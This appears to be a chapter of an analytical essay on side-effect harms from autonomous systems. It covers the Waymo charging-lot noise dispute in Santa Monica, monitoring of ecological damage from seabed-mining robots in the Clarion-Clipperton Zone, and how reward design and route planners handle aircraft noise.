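Even the required noise was partly adjustable. In spring 2025, residents suggested quieter beeps inside the lots and normal ones on the street. Hall (2025) reports in *Waymo reduces noise inside local storage depots* that Waymo made that change in July, after consulting federal regulators.

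Waymo says the reduction is more than 90%, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. The beeps would sound about half as loud if that figure refers to sound energy, or about a quarter as loud if it refers to sound pressure.

The evidence that this helped is mixed. Waymo's lawsuit quotes the city as saying in September that noise complaints had subsided. But by the city's count in November, more than half of the year's complaints had arrived since August. Both could be true if complaints fell in late summer and rose again in autumn. By then residents were also describing humming motors, clunks as cars crossed manhole covers, and ticking and swooshing from charging cars. The quieter setting doesn't apply on public streets, so a car backing up outside the lots still beeps at full volume.

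The alley made matters worse. Waymo says the city's own transport department asked it to send cars through the alley, which took them off the streets but brought them close to people's bedrooms. In court papers, the city said sounds echoed off the buildings "like a canyon". On the night of 2 November 2025, dozens of Waymo cars filled the alley from end to end, and attendants took about 20 minutes to clear them. As in San Francisco, identical cars returning to the same place got in each other's way.

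In December, the city asked Waymo to keep cars from circulating within half a mile of the lots at night. Romy Ganschow, the city's chief deputy attorney, told The Samohi that Waymo had said circulating farther away would be too burdensome. The change would also have moved some of the noise to other streets, as rerouting Amazon's drones probably did in Richardson.

The noise probably comes at night because of taxi demand. Fewer people want a taxi at 3 a.m., so Waymo loses the fewest rides by taking cars off the road to charge then. A schedule designed only to minimise lost rides would therefore bring many cars back while the neighbours were asleep.

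### What each side argues

Residents want to sleep, and the city argues that the overnight noise, lights and traffic are a public nuisance. It says it offered Waymo several alternatives to closing at night. The City Council voted 6–0 on 18 November 2025 to demand a shutdown from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m.

Waymo argues that its permits, issued in October 2023, explicitly allow charging 24 hours a day and that state law limits cities' power to interfere with charging stations. The city replies that the state law covers how companies get permission to install chargers, not how they operate them. Waymo also points out that the city never cited it for a violation.

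In Waymo's favor, city staff measured the noise and found no breach of local noise standards, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica Orders Waymo to Halt Overnight Operations at Charging Facilities*. Neither side seems to have published the decibel readings. But the city's nuisance claim also relies on how long the noise lasts, how close the homes are and how quiet the area otherwise is at night. A sound can stay within a decibel limit and still wake people, much as drones can bother people while staying far below the FAA's DNL threshold.

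A few protesters blocked Waymo's cars with traffic cones or stood in front of them until a queue formed, which they called "stacking". Waymo attributes about 15% of reported congestion incidents to one resident's deliberate obstruction, which would leave about 85% with other causes.

The dispute has also made complaining more burdensome. In April 2026, residents who had given statements for the city received subpoenas for their messages, photographs and videos about Waymo. One of them, Nancy Taylor, told The Samohi that responding had taken about 16 hours. Waymo has a legitimate interest in testing evidence against it, but neighbours who expect to be subpoenaed may not report the next problem.

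### The injunction and the appeal

Waymo sued on 17 December 2025 to keep its Santa Monica charging lots open at night, and the city countersued a week later. On 27 July 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips banned overnight operations at the lots until the trial. According to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026), the judge found that the city would probably win its nuisance claim and that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, which could still offer night rides with cars charged by day. Waymo had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic, but not enough, according to Fox LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*.

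The ban was in force for less than three weeks. On 7 August, Phillips refused to suspend it, but a week later the Court of Appeal did so temporarily, before the city had filed its response. In September, the court extended the suspension until it decides the appeal. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) describes the ban as overturned, but the order it quotes only suspends the ban. The suspension let Waymo use the lots all night again, while a trial had yet to decide whether they are a nuisance.

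### Why one problem took weeks and another took years

Somebody complained about each of the problems below, so complaints alone don't explain why Waymo fixed some faster than others.

| Problem | First complaints | Main obstacle to a fix | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honking in San Francisco | Summer 2024 | Finding every situation that set off the horns | Stopped by 19 August 2024 |
| Beeping inside the Santa Monica lots | February 2025 | Federal safety rules | Quieter from July 2025 |
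| Overnight traffic and charging in Santa Monica | February 2025 | Cost to Waymo's service | Unresolved in September 2026 |

Honking was the hardest of the three to diagnose but the easiest to give up, because honking at another Waymo served no purpose. The reversing beeps and overnight traffic had obvious causes, but Waymo had to consult regulators before making the beeps quieter, and ending the overnight traffic would leave fewer cars ready for passengers. Waymo argues that charging at night is essential to its service across Los Angeles.

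Waymo made some concessions despite the cost. It says it halved the time cars spend at the lots and charged fewer cars than its permits allow. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo operations persist despite Nov. 26 deadline to end overnight work* reports that Waymo also closed the 1222 Broadway lot overnight from mid-March to mid-April 2025. Waymo could therefore manage without one lot at night for a while, at least when its commercial service in Santa Monica was new, but this doesn't show that it could close both permanently.

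As with drone bases, a city has the most influence before a depot opens. Santa Monica has since adopted rules for fleet charging sites near homes. In nearby Culver City, where Voltera is based, staff proposed a 45-day moratorium in August 2026 to give the city time to write its own policy. The proposal needed four council votes and failed, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Council Refuses Moratorium on AV Fleet Facilities* (2026). City hall sources cited in the article said several companies already had permits in progress.

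## Seabed mining robots and the monitoring of slow ecological harm

Waymo learned about its honking cars from the people they woke, but a seabed mine has no neighbours to complain. Mining companies are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone (CCZ), a region of the eastern Pacific where the seabed is more than 4 km deep. If a machine harms the animals there, nobody will know until a ship brings up mud samples and biologists count the animals in them.

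A mining company would sell the metal but bear little of the harm, because the Clarion-Clipperton Zone (CCZ) lies outside any country's waters. The International Seabed Authority, created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, regulates mining there. Commercial seabed mining had not started anywhere by January 2026, according to Impossible Metals (2026), an American company developing a mining robot. All the evidence on harm therefore comes from tests and experiments.

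### Life on and around the nodules

The companies want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. They form over millions of years as minerals settle out of seawater, and they lie loose on soft mud. The animals among them are sparse but varied. The table shows typical densities in the CCZ, taken from *The environmental impacts of deep-sea mining*, a 2026 review by Glover, Arias and colleagues.

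| Group | Size | Number per square metre | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megafauna | Over about 1 cm | 0.1–1 | Sea cucumbers, brittle stars, soft corals |
| Macrofauna | Over 0.3 mm | 100–1,000 in the mud | Worms, small crustaceans, molluscs |
| Meiofauna | Over 0.032 mm | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Nematode worms, tiny crustaceans |

Sponges and corals grow on the nodules, which are often the only hard surface in a wide area. Smaller animals live inside the nodules. Pape, Bezerra and colleagues (2021) reported in *Potential impacts of polymetallic nodule removal on deep-sea meiofauna* that meiofauna live in the crevices of nodules, with more animals in larger nodules.

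Impossible Metals compares these plains to a desert and argues that mining belongs where there is the least living matter. It says about 75% of nickel now comes from rainforests. Glover and colleagues agree that the CCZ has little living matter, but they call the idea of a desert-like deep sea a myth. They cite an estimate of 6,000 to 8,000 animal species in the zone, only 436 of which have names. Biologists don't know whether mining would drive any of them extinct, because they have hardly sampled the rest of the deep plains and can't tell which species also live elsewhere.

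Damage lasts a long time on the deep seabed because little food sinks that far and new mud builds up by only 1.5 to 11.5 mm every thousand years, according to *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* by Jones, Arias and colleagues (2025). At the faster rate, a furrow 20 cm deep would take more than 17,000 years to fill. The nodules' recovery rate is practically zero, so animals that need a hard surface may find little to settle on within any period people can plan for.

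### Crawling collectors and picking robots

Most companies plan to use a tracked collector up to 15 metres wide. It drives over the seabed, collects nodules along with the surface mud, and pipes the nodules to a ship. Eva Stewart, a biologist who led a study of a 2022 trial, says in The Chemical Engineer's *Deep-sea mining found to significantly reduce life on the seabed* that the machine removes about the top 5 cm of mud, where most of the animals live.

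The collector also raises a plume, a cloud of mud that settles on the ground nearby. Glover and colleagues report that after a two-day test of a collector 4 metres wide, the settled layer was about 3 cm thick within 100 metres of the track. It was still detectable at 1,500 metres but not visible beyond 1,800. They expect a commercial mine to extract about three million tonnes of nodules a year and to need about 8,500 square kilometres of seabed over 20 years, roughly the area of Crete.

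These collectors are not autonomous. Operators on a ship controlled the one that the Ocean Minerals Company tested in 1979, which Jones and colleagues describe as the blueprint for most modern operations in the CCZ. Operators also remotely controlled the two large collectors that companies tested in 2021 and 2022.

Impossible Metals' Eureka is meant to work without a pilot. It hovers about a metre above the mud, finds nodules with a stereo camera and picks them up one at a time with robotic arms. It rises or sinks by pumping water out of or into its tanks, so it needs no pipe to the ship. *Impossible Metals’ Eureka underwater miner* by Jackson quotes the company's chief technology officer, Jason Gillham, as saying its systems "are designed around maximising an economic throughput of material". The robot's local objective is to maximise that throughput, within limits on which nodules it may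 take.

The prototype, Eureka II, picked up nodule-like rocks in a Canadian harbour in November 2024. It later ran autonomously at a depth of one mile (1.6 km), according to Ocean Mining Intel's *Impossible Metals Announces Successful Deep-Water Test of AUV*. That is less than half the depth of the nodule fields.

The company plans to test a larger model, Eureka III, on real nodules in Germany's contract area in the CCZ. The test was first planned for early 2026, but the International Seabed Authority's *Review of the environmental impact statement* (2026) now lists it for the third quarter of 2027, with a 16-armed robot working for four days on a plot of 250 by 45 metres. In June 2026 the Authority's secretariat was still asking for details of the robot's readiness, sensors and control system, and of the plumes it would make. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission was due to begin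 its review at its next meeting, from late June into July.

### What the cameras can detect

Eureka's vision software classifies everything in view as seabed, nodules or anything else, and treats anything else as life to avoid. This is an advantage in the CCZ because the software does not have to recognise species that biologists have not described.

The rule has exceptions, though. In August 2024 Impossible Metals discussed its test plans with six outside scientists. One question was about small, common animals such as sponges, which can sit on a large share of the nodules in an area. *Scientific Community Input on Eureka III Test in BGR Contract Area (CCZ)* (Impossible Metals, 2024) records the company's answer that it would train the software not to avoid them, probably because a robot that spared every nodule with a sponge on it would collect too little. The designers have therefore chosen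 to disregard a harm that the robot can detect.

The company and the independent researchers also disagree about how many visible animals there are. Impossible Metals says animals larger than 1 cm occur every few kilometres. By Glover and colleagues' figures, the small plot for the 2027 test would hold between 1,100 and 11,000 of them.

Jones and colleagues counted an average of 0.33 animals larger than 2 cm per square metre on undisturbed seabed. If a fleet passed over 400 square kilometres in a year and overlooked one such animal in ten, it would overlook about 13 million, although not all of them would be on a nodule that the robots picked. The company seems not to have published how often its software misses an animal. The Deep Sea Mining Campaign, an advocacy group, calls the system untested and implausible at the intended speed, according to Scoop's *New Report Exposes Impossible Metals’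 Claims As Scientifically Baseless*.

Even perfect software would miss most of the life on the seabed, because most of it is too small to photograph. For each animal big enough to photograph, the same patch of seabed holds very roughly a thousand macrofauna and a hundred thousand meiofauna, as well as microbes. An arm that lifts a nodule also takes whatever lives in its crevices.

The cameras are also badly placed to detect the mud plume. The company says the cameras face forward and the robot will mostly travel into the current, so disturbed mud stays behind it. This keeps the view clear for picking, but the robot collects no pictures of its own plume. The company says the plume will be a fraction of a crawler's, which is plausible for a machine that doesn't drive on the seabed, but it estimates that about 20 robots would have to work together to match one crawler.

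The gap is different for the loss of hard surface across a region, where the difficulty is knowing how much the animals can lose. Each robot covers only the strip below it, but the software measures every nodule, so a fleet's pooled records would provide the data for a running total of the hard surface removed, as with Amazon's drones.

### Leaving a fixed share of the nodules

Impossible Metals has committed to leave 60% of the nodules by number, which is 30% by mass because the robots choose the largest. The average nodule they take would weigh 3.5 times as much as the average one they leave. If all nodules have the same shape, surface area grows with mass to the power of two-thirds, and about 39% of the hard surface would remain. Pape and colleagues' finding suggests that large nodules also hold more crevice animals each.

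Impossible Metals told the scientists that any nodule the robot leaves because of an animal counts toward the share left behind. In most places, avoiding animals would therefore change which nodules remain but not increase their number.

Impossible Metals took the 30% figure from the international target of protecting 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030, not from an ecological study. That target applies to whole areas, not to the share of a habitat that survives inside a mine. The Deep Sea Mining Campaign objected that the company's targets seemed to be based on finance. Impossible Metals called this criticism constructive and ran new simulations, in which profit peaked when the robots took only about 6% of the nodules by number, or 20% by mass, always choosing the largest.

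That would leave each patch much less disturbed, but the robots would need to cover 3.5 times as much seabed (70/20) for the same tonnage. If both sets of figures apply to the same deposit, the robots would take about half as many nodules in total. Whether this is better for the animals depends on the shape of the damage curve, as with wheel tracks. Spreading the work out is better if a patch can lose 6% of its nodules with little effect, but the larger area may matter more if lights, noise and settling mud cause most of the harm.

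A rule that requires fleets to leave a share also needs a fixed baseline. If one fleet leaves 30% by mass of what it finds and a second fleet later does the same, only 9% of the original mass would remain, even though both followed the rule. A limit on the total removed from a region would prevent this, but someone would have to record how much every operator removed.

The company asked the scientists whether it should leave nodules in connected patches or at random. They replied that the question was hard to answer without knowing which animals were present and how their larvae move, and advised measuring the disturbance from sediment first.

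### Separating mining from natural change

Even on the deep seabed, animal numbers rise and fall with the food supply. Researchers who count animals only before and after mining may therefore attribute a natural decline to the machine, or miss damage because a natural increase masked it.

A before-after-control-impact design also samples a similar site that nobody mines, which helps separate the effects of mining from other changes. For example, if more food reaches the whole region between the two surveys, the number of animals biologists count in standard samples of mud could change at both sites.

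| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mined site | 200 | 210 | +5% |
| Control site | 160 | 240 | +50% |

The mined site taken alone suggests that mining did no harm. Comparing the two sites only after mining suggests a loss of 12.5%, which is also misleading because the mined site had more animals to begin with. The full design uses all four numbers:

remaining share = (210/200) / (240/160) = 1.05/1.5 = 0.70

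Without mining, the site would presumably have followed the control and risen by half, to 300 animals. It has 210, so mining removed 30%.

This calculation assumes that extra food multiplies the number of animals at every site by the same factor. If it adds the same number of animals at every site, the mined site should have reached 280, and the loss is 25%. A single control site may also have had an unusual year of its own. Good designs therefore repeat the comparison over several control sites and earlier surveys. Only three of the 12 nodule-mining tests and simulated disturbances that Glover and colleagues reviewed had a replicated design of this kind.

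### A trial in 2022 and a track from 1979

One of the best-designed studies examined an October 2022 trial in which The Metals Company and its partner Allseas ran a remotely operated collector in the CCZ. Biologists from the Natural History Museum in London, the University of Gothenburg and Britain's National Oceanography Centre took 80 samples over four expeditions, three before the trial and the fourth two months after it. They collected 4,350 macrofaunal animals and identified 788 species.

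In the collector's tracks, the number of animals fell by 37% and the number of species by 32%, according to the National Oceanography Centre (2025). At the control sites, numbers rose or stayed level, so a natural decline can't explain the loss. The controls were necessary because earlier surveys had shown that numbers were changing naturally before any mining. In Davis's *Deep-sea mining reduces number of seafloor animals by almost 40%*, Stewart says climate cycles may have caused these changes by altering the food supply.

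The fall in the number of species is harder to interpret, because a smaller sample usually contains fewer species, and measures of diversity that don't depend on sample size showed no change in the tracks. At sites about 400 metres away, where the plume settled, some species became more dominant while the total number of animals held steady, so counting animals alone would not have detected the change.

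The Metals Company commissioned the study, as the Authority's rules require contractors to do, but the result was unfavorable to its machine. The main limitation is that two months is long enough to measure the initial loss but not recovery.

In March 1979, the Ocean Minerals Company drove a collector 9 metres wide across the Clarion-Clipperton Zone for four days. Jones and colleagues surveyed the track in 2023 with a remotely operated vehicle and compared it with a control site about 2 km away and with photographs from 1978. The marks looked much as they had 44 years earlier.

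Larger animals were still scarce. Where the machine had collected nodules, there were always fewer than 0.1 per square metre, compared with 0.33 at the control site and 0.28 in the old photographs. If the machine had removed all of them in 1979, they would have recovered at less than about 0.8% a year since then, and would need more than 80 years to regain half their original number. Some mobile animals had returned, as had xenophyophores, single-celled organisms that can grow as wide as a hand.

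Macrofauna in the mud were almost as numerous near the track as at the control site. But some of the 13 samples taken near the track probably came from beside it, because the researchers could position them only to within about 5 metres and only 2 contained no nodules. Nobody had counted macrofauna there in 1979, so the numbers may have recovered or may never have fallen much.

The 2022 trial recorded a clear initial loss, which makes recovery the more likely explanation. After researchers ploughed the seabed off Peru in 1989, macrofauna also regained their numbers within about seven years, but the mix of species remained different, and microbial activity was still low after 26 years. That area has a richer food supply than the CCZ.

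The evidence on plumes is mixed. Jones and colleagues found up to about 10 mm of extra mud between the nodules beside the 1979 track, but also more large animals than at the control site. Off Peru, researchers could still detect harm to large animals from settled mud after 26 years. A commercial mine would raise mud for decades, so a four-day test may be a poor guide to its plume.

None of these machines picked up nodules one at a time. The robot might do much less harm to the mud, but it would still remove the hard surface that the nodules provide. The animals slowest to recover in the 1979 track were among the larger ones, many of which depend on that surface.

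### How long a fleet would run before anyone knew

In the 2022 trial, three years passed between the last samples and the published results, mostly because identifying hundreds of unfamiliar species is slow. A mine of the size Glover and colleagues describe would clear about 425 square kilometres a year. Over the same delay, it would clear nearly 1,300 square kilometres, or 15% of its area, before the first results arrived. A regulator could ask for simple counts sooner, but would miss changes like the one at the plume sites.

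Small losses are also hard to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a survey will detect a loss that is really there. For a design with four groups of samples (mined and control, before and after), a rough formula for the number of samples in each group is

n = 4 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (v/d)² ≈ 31.4 · (v/d)²

Here d is the loss to be detected, and v is the typical variation between samples, both as a share of the average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives a power of 80%, and the 4 accounts for the sampling error in each group. The table assumes, for illustration, that v is 30%. Its last column uses the pace of the 2022 study, which took more than 160 days at sea to collect 80 samples.

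| Loss to be detected | Samples per group | Total samples | Days at sea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| 37% | 21 | 84 | 168 |
| 20% | 71 | 284 | 568 |
| 10% | 283 | 1,132 | 2,264 |

To detect a loss half as large, a survey needs about four times as many samples. With only three samples per group, it could reliably detect only a near-total loss. A study of Patania II, a collector tested in 2021, had three replicates and found no significant effect on meiofauna, which is weak evidence that the collector had no effect.

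The same problem affects the plan for Eureka III. The scientists the company consulted asked for at least three replicates and warned against trying to answer too many questions at once. They thought the most useful comparison was between the robot and Patania II. Impossible Metals (2025) nevertheless planned two settings, taking 90% of nodules for two days and 50% for another two. It made the gap wide so that a difference might show. The German institute that runs the monitoring will use the same reference site as for Patania II, which should help the comparison. It plans to sample before the test, immediately after it, and again two and three years later, so the last results would arrive in 2030 at the earliest.

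A limit on harm is useful only if the monitoring can detect a breach. If a regulator sets the limit at a 20% loss but pays for surveys that can detect only losses of 37% or more, a mine could exceed the limit for years while the surveys showed no significant change. The regulator could instead allow mining to continue only while the data rule out a loss above the limit. The company would then have a reason to collect more samples, because having too few could force it to stop mining.

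The regulator also needs to set the limit before mining starts. Otherwise a company can argue after each survey that the decline is natural or too small to matter. But researchers have not yet settled what the limits should be. MiningImpact3, a European project partly funded by the Belgian science policy office (BELSPO, 2024), aims to develop thresholds for serious harm. Its researchers will also revisit earlier test sites five years after the disturbance.

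Biological results come so late that a fleet would also need limits based on faster measurements. Robots could log the area they have covered and the nodules they have removed, and instruments moored nearby could measure mud in the water. Operators could act on any of these within days. The slower animal counts could then determine whether the fleet may grow. The Deep Sea Mining Campaign's *Impossible Metals = Impossible Promises* (2025) warned that the consequences of Impossible Metals' mining would become evident only in long-term studies, too late to reverse them. The company responded with a similar proposal, to start with a small share of the nodules and perhaps take more as evidence comes in. This would meet much of the objection if each expansion had to wait for the surveys, but not if the fleet grew on a fixed schedule.

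Stopping the robots should be easy in practice, because each one has to surface to unload and the crew can decide not to send it down again. The legal power to stop them is less certain, because although the Authority's council can order a company to suspend work to prevent serious harm under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, without an agreed threshold the company can dispute whether the harm is serious. The Authority's rules for commercial mining were still in draft in January 2026, and 31 countries have called for some form of ban, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

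Some mines may not come under the Authority. US law lets American companies apply to mine in international waters, and President Trump has fast-tracked the industry (Scientific American, *How Will Deep-Sea Mining, which Trump Just Fast-Tracked, Change the Ocean Forever?*). In practice, the US government would hold the power to stop work at a mine with an American licence.

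## Air traffic software trained to count noise

Software can estimate the noise under an aircraft immediately from the aircraft's height, whereas counting the animals on a mined patch of seabed takes years. Designers can therefore include noise directly in the training objective. A group based mainly at the University of Texas at Austin tried this with reinforcement learning on simulated air taxis.

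In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error. At each step it receives observations, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. Over many simulated runs, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more total reward. A side effect influences the policy only if it changes the reward.

Urban air mobility (UAM) is the use of small aircraft for trips within a city. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (Murthy, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) rewards aircraft for flying quietly and keeping apart. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (Murthy, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also factors in the energy needed to climb.

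### The simulated airspace

Both papers simulate 136 aircraft over South Austin, flying between 10 landing sites along 19 two-way corridors. The corridors have five levels, 500 feet apart, from 1,000 to 3,000 feet (about 300 to 900 metres). An aircraft can't leave its assigned route and can only climb, descend or stay at its current level. It has to finish one change of level before starting another.

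Each aircraft observes its own height, its last action and any change of level in progress. It also receives the relative height, distance and last action of every aircraft within 2.5 km. All the aircraft run the same policy, but each decides for itself without a central controller.

### Three penalties in one reward

In the later paper, the reward at each step is a weighted sum:

R = ρₙ·N + ρₛ·S + ρₑ·E

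N is the noise term, S the separation term and E the energy term. All three are zero or negative, so they act as penalties, and the weights ρ set their relative importance.

The noise term starts from the sound exposure level that one passing aircraft produces on the ground. The researchers fitted a curve to NASA's acoustic simulations of a four-rotor electric aircraft, where z is the height in feet:

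L(z) = 88.09 + 3.21·log₁₀ z − 2.62·(log₁₀ z)²

This gives about 74 dB at 1,000 feet and 67.5 dB at 3,000 feet, so one flight at the lowest level delivers as much sound energy as four or five at the highest. The noise term rescales the result to run from −1 at the lowest level to 0 at the highest:

N = −[L(z) − L(3,000)] / [L(1,000) − L(3,000)]

Both papers print this formula without the minus sign, but they treat the term as a penalty.

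The separation term penalises an aircraft for sharing a level with others. Another aircraft within 150 metres counts as 1, and a more distant one counts for less, down to zero at 2.5 km. The total is divided by ten, so one aircraft within 150 metres adds a penalty of 0.1. The energy term adds 0.05 for an aircraft's first climb of 500 feet, 0.10 for its second, and so on.

Suppose separation has a weight of 0.95 and noise 0.05. Descending from 3,000 to 2,500 feet then adds about 0.009 per step to an aircraft's noise penalty, while staying beside a very close neighbour adds a penalty of 0.095, so the aircraft does better to descend. In the first paper, every neighbour on the same level added a penalty of 0.1, whatever its distance. With a noise weight of 0.7, the same descent would add about 0.13 and each neighbour only 0.03, so an aircraft would need at least five neighbours to make moving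 to an empty level worthwhile.

### Quiet flight crowds the top level

The results of the first paper fit this arithmetic. At noise weights of 0.7 or more, every aircraft flew at the top level, where crowding brought them within 150 metres of each other more often. When noise had little weight, they spread over all five levels, which kept them apart but put more of them close to the ground.

In the later paper, noise began to dominate at a weight of only about 0.2, probably because its reward formula penalised distant neighbours less. The same weight can therefore have very different effects in two reward formulas. Below that weight, the aircraft reached a useful compromise by climbing to reduce noise, descending to avoid each other and then climbing again.

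Reducing noise and saving energy were harder to reconcile. Each extra 500 feet of cruising height added about 5% to the energy used on a trip, so cruising at 3,000 feet took about 20% more energy than cruising at 1,000 feet. Aircraft trained mainly to save energy stayed at 1,000 feet, and each reduction in noise required more climbing.

Murthy and colleagues also compared a learned policy with a simple round-robin rule across 20 traffic schedules. Under the rule, streams of traffic take turns at each crossing while the other aircraft wait in the air. The learned policy used weights of 0.95 for separation and 0.05 for noise.

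| Result | Round-robin rule | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times two aircraft came too close, per run | 0 | 4.3 |
| Average noise increase over background | 24.5 dB | 23.6 dB |
| Highest noise increase | 43.4 dB | 38.9 dB |
| Average travel time | 635 s | 585 s |
| Average time halted in the air | 93 s | 0 s |
| Climbs of one level, per aircraft | 1.5 | 10.6 |

The learned policy saved 50 seconds per trip, but most people would not notice the average noise difference of 0.8 dB. The policy also let aircraft come too close to each other about four times per run, although the researchers give safety the highest priority. The comparison doesn't include energy use, and either method could have used more. The learned policy's aircraft climbed a total of more than 5,000 feet on an average trip, while the rule kept aircraft waiting longer than the 60 seconds of hovering the paper assumes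 for take-off and landing combined.

The noise levels look too high. If 136 aircraft passed over one neighbourhood at 1,000 feet within an hour, their combined average would be about 60 dB by the paper's formulas. *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, assigned a background level of 45 dB to Austin's quietest neighbourhoods, so even there the increase would be only about 15 dB. The software may have counted a full flyover at every time step instead of once per pass. That would also inflate the noise from aircraft waiting in the air, and so exaggerate the learned policy's advantage.

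### Every flight pays the same price

The noise penalty at each moment depends only on the aircraft's current height. At the same height, the fiftieth aircraft over a house therefore gets the same penalty as the first, and an aircraft over a quiet garden gets the same penalty as one over a motorway. The aircraft have no data on how much noise a neighbourhood has already received that day, or even on which neighbourhood is below them.

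The researchers calculate a total for each zone, but they use it only to score the policies and don't give it to the aircraft. The total is the average noise level of all the flights combined, calculated much like DNL but over one hour, minus the background level.

Penalising each aircraft separately for its noise is reasonable if only sound energy matters, because energies add, so the total falls if every aircraft flies higher. The method fails if the harm from one more flight depends on how many came before, as it would if people tolerated ten flights a day but not fifty. The routes are also fixed, so the software can't send an aircraft around a neighbourhood that has already had too much noise.

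Unlike the noise term, the later paper's energy term increases the penalty with every further climb, and each aircraft observes the number of climbs so far. A noise term could use the same method with a flight count for each neighbourhood, but all the aircraft would have to share that count. If the penalty rose without the aircraft observing the count, the policy could not distinguish the first flight of the day from the fiftieth and would learn only an average response.

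### Two routes over two neighbourhoods

Suppose a drone company makes 100 flights a day and can use two equally long routes. The northern route crosses a neighbourhood with 1,000 residents, and the southern route crosses one with 1,200. All the flights are equally loud. A planner that minimises total exposure, meaning flights multiplied by the residents below them, will send all 100 flights over the northern neighbourhood.

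A cap of 60 flights per neighbourhood would force 40 onto the southern route. The company could instead use a rising penalty, in which the first flight over a neighbourhood adds one point per resident, the second adds two, and so on. The first flight would go north, because that would add 1,000 points, compared with 1,200 for the southern route. The next would go south, because a second northern flight would add 2,000.

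| Rule | Northern flights | Southern flights | Total exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise the total | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Cap of 60 each | 60 | 40 | 108,000 |
| Rising charge | 55 | 45 | 109,000 |

The rising charge increases total exposure by 9% but nearly halves the number of flights over the northern neighbourhood. A cap of 60 flights a day over each neighbourhood has no effect until one of them reaches it, so on a day with 50 flights, all of them would still go north. But only a cap limits growth, because if the company doubled its flights, the noise would double for both neighbourhoods under the rising charge, while the cap would limit the company to 120 flights a day.

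Measuring harm in decibels can make the imbalance worse. A second flight over a street adds 3 dB to the first, but the 101st adds only 0.04 dB to the first hundred. Software that minimises the average increase in decibels is therefore biased towards routing flights over the street that is already loudest.

A rising charge assumes that each additional flight bothers people more than the last. If residents are already as annoyed as they can be after 20 flights, it may be better to route the remaining flights over the same street and perhaps compensate the people who live there.

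### Research on sharing noise

Several recent planners can choose routes but still minimise total noise impact. *Noise-Aware Fleet Scheduling for On-Demand Urban Air Mobility with Alternative Flight Paths* (Chen, Kronqvist and colleagues, 2026) schedules 100 trips over Stockholm using maps of population and existing noise. Giving the planner four routes between each pair of landing sites instead of one reduced noise exposure by 15% and increased the distance flown by 11%. However, each route has a fixed noise penalty, regardless of how many aircraft have already used it. *Delivery route optimization for network efficiency* (Henry, Guitart and colleagues, 2025) uses the estimated number of highly annoyed people, which also doesn't show whether the same people are affected every day.

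To address fairness, Gao and colleagues divided Austin into 292 neighbourhoods and planned an hour of air taxi traffic between 19 landing sites. Their software limits each neighbourhood's noise to 25 dB above its background level. It can also favour the worst-off neighbourhoods by giving no credit for further noise reductions in any neighbourhood that is already better off than the worst-off one by more than a chosen margin.

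When the software minimised average noise, a few neighbourhoods in the centre had extremely high predicted annoyance. When it shared noise equally, with about the same amount of traffic, predicted annoyance was much more even across the city. In a wider comparison, the plans that shared noise equally served considerably less demand on average. But those plans also shared flights more equally among routes, so noise sharing alone didn't cause the loss.

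The limit applies to each hour separately, so traffic could reach it in every hour of the day. It is also generous. Gao and colleagues cite a 1971 US Environmental Protection Agency report in which communities typically threatened legal action when noise was about 21 dB above the background. That scale uses a 24-hour measure, so the comparison is rough, but a cap of 25 dB would not guarantee a quiet neighbourhood.

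Measuring noise against the background also makes loud neighbourhoods attractive places to fly over. In *Low-altitude aircraft will reshape noise exposure across global cities*, Feng and Kang (2026) modelled identical flights over districts of ten cities. With heavy air taxi traffic, noise rose by more than 20 dB in some London and New York courtyards that buildings had shielded from the road. The aircraft alone reached 55 dB, averaged over the day with extra weight for evening and night, across about 12.5% of both the Tokyo and Santiago districts. But they pushed only 0.4% of the Tokyo district over that level for the first time, compared with 3.8% in Santiago, because Tokyo's roads were already loud.

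Flying over loud roads would protect the courtyards, but it would add noise for people who already hear the most. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Annoyance and Drones* notes that minority neighbourhoods in the United States already bear a disproportionate share of noise, and suggests requiring drone operators to show that they have considered this. A planner could address both concerns by limiting the total noise in each neighbourhood as well as the increase.

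### What the simulations assume about annoyance

These simulations had no human listeners. The Austin studies use sound predicted for a NASA concept aircraft, and Gao and colleagues convert it to annoyance with a scale developed decades before delivery drones. A simulation with an accurate acoustic model can show that one plan produces less sound than another, but it can't test the assumed link between sound and annoyance.

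Whether to spread flights or concentrate them depends on how annoyance changes with the number of flights. If the designers assume it rises steeply, the software will spread flights, and its score will improve whether or not residents are happier. To test the assumption, researchers would need to survey people who live under different numbers of real flights, preferably before and after a route change. They would also need to follow these people for months, since people may get used to the sound or become less tolerant of it.

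### Wing's design for a running total

Wing's patent *Mitigating noise exposure to unmanned aerial vehicles* (Kubie, Woodworth and colleagues, 2019) describes a flight planner that keeps a database with a running noise score for each property. A flight raises the scores of the properties it affects, by an amount that can depend on its loudness, distance and duration, and the scores then decay at a set rate. Once a property's score passes a threshold, the planner becomes increasingly likely to route new flights around it.

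This is the same accumulation model as for the worn lawn, with the score's decay rate as the recovery rate. Suppose each flight adds one point and a score loses 10% a day. A property with n flights a day will settle at a score of n/0.1, or 10n. A threshold of 100 points therefore allows about 10 flights a day in the long run, although the property could receive many more on a single day after a quiet week.

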